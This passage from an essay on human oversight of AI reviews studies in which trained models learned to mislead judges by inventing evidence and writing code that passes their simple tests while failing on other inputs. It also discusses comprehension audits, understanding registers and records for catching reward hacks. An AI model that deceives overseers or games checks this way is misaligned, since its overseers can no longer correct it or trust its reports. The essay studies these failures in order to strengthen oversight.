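Training raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 9 percentage points for the answers and by 14 points for the programs, but the share of responses that were correct barely changed. In one version of the experiment, the judges accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

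The trained models had learned to get past the judges' usual checks. When answering the questions, they picked out or invented evidence for a wrong answer and argued for it consistently, so the judges could not rely on the contradictions that had helped some of Kim and colleagues' participants. The students who judged programs had typically written two or three simple tests for each, so the researchers set the training reward to count a program as good if it passed the two simplest tests. The trained model's programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, and could pass the judges' tests while failing on other inputs.

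Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly recognised a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models that had become misleading through ordinary training.

### Persuasion without the means to judge

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, names what these results have in common. He distinguishes language that gets something done from language that helps a listener see what is the case, and he worries about language of the first kind that looks like the second: "explanation-shaped output calibrated for approval rather than truth". In his reading, Bansal, Chen and Kim and their colleagues found that such explanations make advice more persuasive without helping people tell good advice from bad. He offers examples from his own work with AI programmers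 as illustrations, not evidence.

Training can produce such explanations even if no one intends to mislead. Suppose the utility's AI can explain a pump order to Ruth either with a smooth general account or with one that names pumps and dates she can look up in the wiring plan and the log. The table gives invented figures for how often she approves with each.

| | Smooth account | Account she can check |
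|---|---|---|
| Sound order | 80% | 95% |
| Unsound order | 70% | 20% |

An AI rewarded for approval does best if it learns to give Ruth details she can check when an order is sound and a smooth account when it isn't. She then approves 95% of the sound orders and 70% of the unsound ones. If half of all the orders are sound, only 58% of those she approves are sound. If every order came with an account she could check, the figure would be 83%.

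Ruth could refuse every order that came without details. But the AI might then invent details, as Wen and colleagues' models invented evidence, and this would work unless she checked them. If she approves 95% of the unsound orders whose invented details she doesn't check, and none of those whose details she does, she has to check about 79% of these orders to bring their approval rate back down to 20%. She could check fewer if she punished the AI for false details instead of just refusing the order.

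Lumbroso proposes asking for the condition under which a decision would have gone the other way. An AI programmer choosing between two conflicting versions of a file might report only that it kept the newer one. If it adds that the older version still referred to something the team had deleted, a colleague can check that, and the reason would have been different if the older version had been right. At the utility, the AI would have to say what in the wiring plan would have led it to a different order. A made-up condition can still fool an overseer who doesn't test it, but it is specific enough to be tested and found false.

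MONA relies on an overseer to approve only steps whose use she can see, but she can go from approving like Ruth to approving like Martin without noticing. She asks why a step would help, reads the AI's answer and feels that she understands. If the answer persuaded her only because it was well written, her approval depends on the AI's account of the step, as Martin's depended on the AI's claims. Training then rewards the AI for better-written accounts, and she has no sign that anything has changed.

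### Losing the ability to notice

An overseer who relies on an AI while she is still learning a subject may never become able to judge its work. In a 2026 trial, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software developers a learning task and let a randomly chosen group use AI for it. Everyone then took an assessment without AI. Those who had used AI for the task scored 17% lower, and they hadn't finished the task significantly faster. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which reports the trial, the developers who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

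The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment on learning. But the trial had only 52 people, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, by a rough calculation that assumes two equal groups. The trial tested people on something they had just been learning, so it doesn't show that experienced developers lose skills they already have. That makes it more relevant to Peter, the new supervisor, than to Ruth. If Peter learns about the network by having an AI explain each order to him, he may get through his first year as quickly as Ruth did and still be unable to work out the second district. He would then have to trust the AI on whether its next order was sound.

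### What tasks with known answers cannot show

Researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice only if they know which advice is wrong. Bansal and colleagues left out reviews whose verdict was debatable, Kim and colleagues took their facts from children's reference books, and Wen and colleagues used answers that others had worked out without a time limit. In each study, people missed errors that someone else could have pointed out. When no expert understands a method, nobody can say how many of the approvals were mistakes.

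Zhang's results give some reason to expect more of them, because people relied on the AI less wisely as the decisions got harder. But a biography is hard to judge when its author left out the telling details, which no amount of thought will recover. A new method may be hard to find and still easy to check, as the pump order was once Ruth had the wiring plan. People may therefore judge unfamiliar methods better or worse than these experiments suggest. Experience may not settle the question either, since it protected the doctors who diagnosed skin conditions but not the commentators who took Move 37 for a mistake.

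Most of the participants were also crowd workers or students who spent a few minutes or less on each case. They are a poor model of a panel of engineers with a week to study one proposal, though they may resemble people who give thousands of approvals.

The experiments on AI advice recorded whether people agreed with the AI, not whether they understood. A participant who accepted a right answer on trust counted the same as one who had worked it out. To separate trust from understanding, researchers would have to test the abilities on Hills's list with changed cases, as a comprehension audit would. They could also tell participants afterwards that the source was unreliable and see who could still defend the method. Go would be a good game for these tests, because a strong program can judge moves that professionals can't yet explain. Researchers could show players some of the program's best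 moves and some of its bad ones, each with a persuasive explanation, and compare how well the players thought they understood each move with how well they played on from it.

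## Dividing understanding and trust among people, and recording who holds which

Nobody at the water utility understands everything about the new pump order. Ruth knows how the pumps are wired, Joan knows what her simulation covers, and the crew know how soon a seal leaks if nobody checks it. Most large methods are understood in parts like this. Heidari and Mohseni point out that a group can understand something no single member fully grasps, because its members depend on one another's partial understanding. They also repeat Boyd's warning that group understanding is empty if no member needs to grasp anything.

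Even when every part has someone who understands it, nobody may combine what these people know. If nobody combines the limit of Joan's simulation with the crew's knowledge of seals and the 135-day waits in the schedule, the utility will approve a bad order even though somebody knew each of these facts.

A group that divides understanding among its members has to keep track of who understands which part, who relies on whom, and which parts nobody understands. Several researchers proposed ways to do this in 2026, partly because AI systems now produce more work than people can read.

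### More work than people can review

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't follow. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

They also cite a figure from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. On Anthropic's scale, an AI leads a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level request and a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues observe that this definition does not require the human to understand the work. An approver who had worked out why the result holds, as Ruth did, would meet the definition,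 and so would one who relied on Claude's record, as Martin did. The 26% therefore measures how much work people hand over, but not how much of it they understand.

Bodkin and colleagues studied human review in public software projects run by 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor went from submitting about 6,300 lines of code a quarter to about 17,700. About 80% of changes where they found no trace of AI use still received a formal review from a second person, as before. But by June 2026 reviewers left 46% as many comments per thousand lines on those changes as in early 2024, and 36% as many on changes with traces of AI use.

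If a reviewer wrote the same number of comments as before across 2.8 times as much code, there would be about 35% as many comments per line. The drop is therefore roughly what one would expect if people's capacity for review had stayed the same while the amount of code grew. The comparison is rough because the figures for code and comments cover different groups of people. Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention, since reviewers may have less to say if another AI has already caught the obvious errors. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive.

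### Direct grasp and warranted deference

Barrett and colleagues designed their method for a single important decision, such as whether a company should deploy an AI system. Whoever makes the decision states in writing that they understand enough to make it. They have to support this claim by showing that they understand the system and its surroundings, the argument that the system is safe, and the decision itself, including the consequences if it is wrong. They also have to explain why this is the right decision to consider. A manager could understand the pump order perfectly and still be considering the wrong decision, if the utility should be replacing its worn pumps.

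The decision-maker then records how they hold each part of the case. Direct grasp means they can reconstruct, explain and defend the part themselves. Warranted deference means they can't do this, but they understand what the part contributes and can give defensible grounds for trusting the grasp of the people who produced it. Martin would find it hard to claim warranted deference to the AI. He has grounds for trusting its results, but 40 good results don't show that anyone, or anything, grasps why the order works.

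A claim of direct grasp needs evidence too. Barrett and colleagues look for five capabilities, which build on Elgin's account of understanding:

- **Reason:** trace why the main claims follow from the evidence.
- **Explain:** give the argument in one's own words.
- **Predict:** say what would happen to the case if something changed.
- **Challenge:** find plausible objections to it.
- **Revise:** say how the case would have to change to go on supporting the decision.

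Peter could do the first two but would probably fail at prediction, as he did in the second district. The tests that Barrett and colleagues suggest would check this. In one, an expert secretly changes an assumption, and the decision-maker has to write down the consequences before seeing the expert's answer. In another, the expert plants errors in a plausible analysis without saying how many there are.

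The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they do not understand. Each entry records how well they understand the item (not at all, its role only, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on their understanding it. If it doesn't, they may leave the gap, which Barrett and colleagues call "felicitous ignorance". If it does, they have to close the gap, defer to someone with a stated warrant, or postpone the decision.

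Barrett and colleagues tried the method for twelve weeks on an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Team members played the expert and the decision-maker. RobotCorp wanted an AI agent to write code for its robots, and the team had to consider both honest mistakes and scheming, in which the agent secretly works against the people it serves. They began with a published safety argument from Google DeepMind, but it covered Google's own use of its AI and harm that the team estimated at over $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

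The team couldn't repair the argument for RobotCorp's purpose, so they changed the company's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence. In the register, one member admitted to knowing only the role of the AI model's internal architecture, and judged that this didn't matter. Another didn't understand how the team had derived the central claim, a probability of 1 in 10,000, and admitted that the decision depended on it.

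The trial shows that people can fill in such a register, and that filling it in makes them admit gaps in an argument they helped to write. It doesn't show that the register is accurate. The team devised 33 tests of the decision-maker's grasp but never ran them, so nobody knows whether people who claim direct grasp would pass. Running the tests would take work from the decision-maker and from the experts who have to prepare hidden changes, plant errors and judge the answers. That may be reasonable for one decision about deploying a system, but not for each of the thousands of approvals that train an AI.

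### The pump order in a register

Suppose the utility's manager has to decide whether to start using the AI's order next quarter. He isn't an engineer, but Ruth and Joan both recommend it. His register might start like this.

| Part of the case | How far he grasps it | Does the decision depend on his grasping it? | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the AI computes an order | Not at all | No, because others can judge the order itself | Records the gap |
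| How Joan's simulation works inside | Its role only | No, only its result and the period it covers matter | Records the gap |
| That pumps on a line fail together nine times in ten | Partially | Yes | Defers to Ruth, who compared the wiring plan with the repair log |
| What happens to a pump after day 90 | Not at all | Yes | Holds off until somebody finds out |
| Why the AI chose these particular pumps on each line | Not at all | Yes, because the choice may favour pumps that hide faults | Holds off, or changes the order |

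In the entry about failures, the manager defers to Ruth on whether pumps on a line fail together, which she checked against documents that didn't come from the AI. If he had written that they fail together because of the power supply, he would have been relying on a claim she never tested.

Neither Ruth nor Joan can tell him what happens after day 90. But now that he has asked, Joan can run her simulation for longer. The longer run shows the breakdowns on day 120, and the utility can set a limit of 60 days between services.

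He can deal with the last entry without finding an answer. As in the RobotCorp trial, it can be easier to change the method than to understand it. Ruth's argument supports visiting any one pump on each line, so the utility could pick the pumps at random. The crew might have a longer drive, and Joan would have to rerun her simulation to see how many hours the order still saves, but the decision would no longer depend on why the AI had preferred certain pumps.

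The register omits anything nobody asked about, and the manager might never have thought to ask about day 90. Barrett and colleagues recommend going through every part of the case with a fixed list of prompts, a practice they take from engineers who look for hazards in industrial plants. One of the prompts, "partial", would lead him to ask which part of the year Joan had left out of the simulation.

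### Questioning the people who approved the work

The manager wrote his own register, and he may have been wrong about himself. Bodkin and colleagues propose that outsiders check, through comprehension audits of AI companies. Auditors would pick a piece of finished work, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would have to answer for all of it, even if it included hundreds of runs by AI agents.

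The auditors study the work before they notify anyone. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that the contributors have no time to cram. For up to about ninety minutes, the contributors explain what they made, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. If they learned something only after finishing the work, they have to say so.

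How much the contributors have to know depends on the subject. The auditors expect them to understand deeply the design, how the software behaves and the process that led to it. For the findings and the analysis of results, the auditors expect familiarity and evidence of proper care. They expect much less about why a trained AI model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully explain that. Contributors can divide the work among themselves, as long as each important point has at least one contributor who can answer questions about it.

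Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case, which Claude drafted and they edited. A team has built a program that runs many experiments and automatically passes the best result to other teams. AI wrote about 70% of the code, and colleagues reviewed every change. The team leader describes the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the leader says the program would leave it out. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the finished runs, so an incomplete run could win. Nobody knows whether one ever has, and the team fails the audit.

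After a failure, the company has to pause the release of every system that depends on the work until the auditors confirm that the contributors have fixed the gap. The contributors can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw what it has already released. Individual contributors face no penalty, since people who fear one would hide what they don't know.

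The company doesn't need to audit every contribution. If a fraction f of contributions would fail an audit, n audits chosen at random find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if f is 25%, and 90 if f is 5%. Random audits can therefore show that a company is losing its understanding in general, but a few dozen will probably miss one dangerous contribution among thousands.

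The audits also can't help much with a method that no one can understand. If the utility's AI were a trained program that adjusted every pump's speed from second to second, auditors would expect little explanation of its choices, and the team could pass without knowing why the method works. The audits are better at catching people who could have understood something and didn't try. They wouldn't always catch Ruth if she had the wrong explanation, because she could defend it fluently to any auditor who hadn't thought of the pumps' age.

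No company has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours (about 45 per audit), and the company's staff about 150 hours, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. In a binding scheme, the pauses could burden the company far more than the meetings, and a company that audited itself strictly would bear this burden while its competitors did not. External auditors who depend on the company for income would have a reason to pass it. For these reasons, Bodkin and colleagues would eventually like regulators to require the audits.

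Even if the auditors found few gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors were bad at finding gaps, as Bodkin and colleagues concede. Auditors could learn more by including some teams that they already knew had approved work without reading it.

### What would have changed the decision

Audits happen after the work and cover only some of it. Lumbroso proposes that the record of every consequential choice include the condition that would have reversed it. He defines a rubber stamp as approval that the reviewer would have given whatever the content, so without that condition, a reader of the record cannot tell a decision from a rubber stamp.

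Each record in his own practice has five parts. For the pump order, they might read as follows.

- **Options:** follow the road, visit one pump per power line, or visit every pump at fixed intervals.
- **Recommendation:** visit one pump per line.
- **Rationale:** pumps on a line fail together, so one visit usually shows the state of all six.
- **Confidence:** medium, because the log shows this in only nine cases out of ten.
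- **Falsifier:** if the utility rewires the network so that neighbouring pumps no longer share a line, go back to the road order.

People and AIs often get the last part wrong by giving the consequence of a mistake instead of the evidence that would reveal it. For example, someone at the utility might write that if the order is a mistake, the crew will lose a month. When Lumbroso looked at ten falsifiers from live use of his own convention, all ten had this fault.

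Lumbroso grades a recorded reason by how much a reader can do with it. It is legible if the reader can follow it, contestable if it comes with what would overturn it, and verifiable if the reader can compare it with what the AI actually does. The grade depends on the reader. Lumbroso once had AI systems build a whole mobile app in a programming language he never needed to read. He could try the app to verify their reasons about what it should let people do. Their reasons about the code were legible and contestable to him, but only someone else could verify them. The manager at the utility would be in the same position with the wiring.

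A record can also be false. To test one, Lumbroso would ask a second reader, who took no part in the decision, to predict from the record what the AI would do if the task changed in some way. He would then give both the original and the changed task to the same version of the AI, without showing it the record, and check the prediction. Nobody could do this with a person, who would remember the first decision.

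This could expose a reward hack. Suppose the AI's record mentions only the wiring. A reader would predict that moving the end of the quarter by a month would not change the order. If the AI then puts off the worn pumps by another month, something the record left out is affecting its choice. Lumbroso cautions that a mismatch may also come from missing context or from an AI that answers differently each time, so it is a reason to investigate, not proof. A match shows only that the record predicts the AI's choices, not that the record's premises are true. The test also depends on somebody thinking of moving the end of the quarter.

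Lumbroso hasn't run this test on any of his cases, though he says more than a thousand records from about seventy projects are available for it. He also didn't measure how much time the records take. An AI can write its own records with little human effort, so most of the work would fall to the people who read and test them. The five parts become what he calls "a stamp with more boxes" if nobody does that work.

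A study he cites shows why he wants reasons for individual decisions. In Virginia, judges sentencing people for nonviolent felonies saw a ticked box when a risk score recommended an alternative to prison. Judges complied with the guidelines whether they followed the box or ignored it, so they didn't have to justify either choice. Economists later found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than white defendants with the same risk score. The pattern appeared only in the statistics, because no record showed the grounds for any sentence. As Lumbroso says, the study doesn't show that requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap, since a judge can write a justification for a decision made on other grounds.

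### Approvals that rest on other approvals

In a large organisation, the person who approves a method often relies on someone who relies on someone else. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who defers to the chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. They leave open how the chief executive could show that this deference is justified.

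A chain of signatures can look like a stronger check than it is. Suppose four people must approve each pump order, and each alone would catch 80% of the bad ones. If they judge independently and any of them can stop an order, only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of the bad orders get through. If only the first person judges the order and each of the others relies on the signature before theirs, 20% get through, even though the signed paperwork looks the same.

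Lumbroso argues that when approval counts as success in a chain of AIs, each AI learns what the one above it will accept rather than what the task needs, and the errors build up on the way to the human at the top. If each of four AIs in a row predicts the next verdict correctly 95% of the time, and the errors never cancel out, the work at the bottom matches the human's judgement only 81% of the time, though everyone in the chain still sees an approval rate of 95%. An approval without reasons is therefore only as reliable as all the intermediaries who passed it on, whereas anyone in the chain can examine a reason if it has been passed on unchanged.

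Barrett and colleagues' register suggests a practical rule, though they do not state it. Anyone who defers names the person they defer to, and that person's own register must record either direct grasp, backed by a test, or another name. At the utility, the manager might defer to Ruth on the seals, Ruth to the crew's foreman, and the foreman to the manager, who he supposes has read the supplier's report. Each of them trusts someone sensible, but none of them knows anything about seals. Hardwig held that someone at the end of such a chain must have the evidence, and an auditor who followed the names would find that here nobody does.

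The names also go out of date. If Ruth leaves the utility, the manager's entry will still list him as deferring to her, but nobody can ask her about the next rewiring. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when the expert on an important system leaves, anyone who keeps building on it should have about two months to regain the understanding.

Some chains will end at an AI. Heidari and Mohseni think this is different from ending at a human expert, who understands the method and whom others can question and hold to account. If an AI found the method and no person understands it, the community has a gap in its understanding. They accept that people may use such a result once they have checked it, and they propose labelling it as verified but not understood. Anyone whose argument relies on it should say so, and researchers should work first on explaining the results whose failure would do the most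 harm or on which most others depend. This fits Joan's approval of the pump order better than warranted deference does, because she isn't relying on anyone's understanding of why it works. Funders would bear most of the cost, since money spent on explaining a result that already works can't go to finding new ones.

### Whether an expert may pass on what she was told

A chain can also mislead when an expert repeats someone else's verdict and listeners take it for her own. Jennifer Lackey argues that experts shouldn't do this. Bird and Hills (2024) reject her argument in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*.

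In Lackey's main example, a cancer specialist called Matilda has a day off when a patient's test results arrive. Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them and has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda tells the patient he has pancreatic cancer. Lackey thinks Matilda knows this, since Nancy is reliable, but isn't in a position to assert it. A specialist ought to be able to explain or justify her diagnosis at least in part, and Matilda has only Nancy's word.

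Some critics reply that Matilda doesn't know the diagnosis. Others say she does something wrong, but not because she breaks a rule about knowledge. Carter and Gordon agree with Lackey about the case because they think some assertions require understanding, which Matilda lacks.

Bird and Hills don't think she does anything wrong. They describe a blood specialist whose laboratory analyses the simple tests and sends her only the results, but sends the underlying data when a case is difficult. She relies on the laboratory when she tells a patient that he is anaemic, and nobody would want her to spend her time repeating the analysis. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, announced many findings that his colleagues had worked out. Bird and Hills argue that if Lackey were right, scientists would constantly be asserting things they shouldn't.

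They also think her view leads to an absurd conversation. Matilda could properly tell her patient that Nancy knows he has cancer, and that if Nancy knows it then it is true. But she couldn't tell him that he has cancer.

Another of Lackey's examples is harder to dismiss. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, a congressional committee calls a NASA manager, Smith, to explain the cause. He has neglected his duties, and he repeats what a co-worker told him that morning. Bird and Hills accept that the committee may feel cheated, because it had invited Smith to use his expertise on this question. They don't attribute this to a general requirement that experts speak first-hand. Smith's credentials are a reason to trust his own analysis, but they don't show that he is a good judge of whom to believe. In their variation, a colleague steps in at the last minute and explains that he got the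 answer from a thorough investigator. The committee may be disappointed, but it has no reason to feel cheated.

An overseer who scores an AI's steps is in Smith's position. The utility asks Ruth for her scores because she knows about pumps, but if she merely passes on the AI's verdict, her knowledge gives nobody a reason to trust it. Bird and Hills's defence of Matilda and Whitty also assumes that someone else did the analysis. When an AI both proposes a new method and writes the explanation, there may be nobody in Nancy's role.

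Smith's stand-in avoided the problem by saying where his answer came from, but a training score doesn't include that information. Three points that Ruth gave because she saw how a step would help look the same as three points she gave on the AI's word. The utility could record the basis for each score and reward the AI only for steps that Ruth had marked as her own judgement, though it would then have fewer scores to train on. Ruth might also sincerely mark a score as her own judgement when the AI's explanation had merely read well, so someone would have to sample those scores and ask her what she would have said if the wiring had been different.
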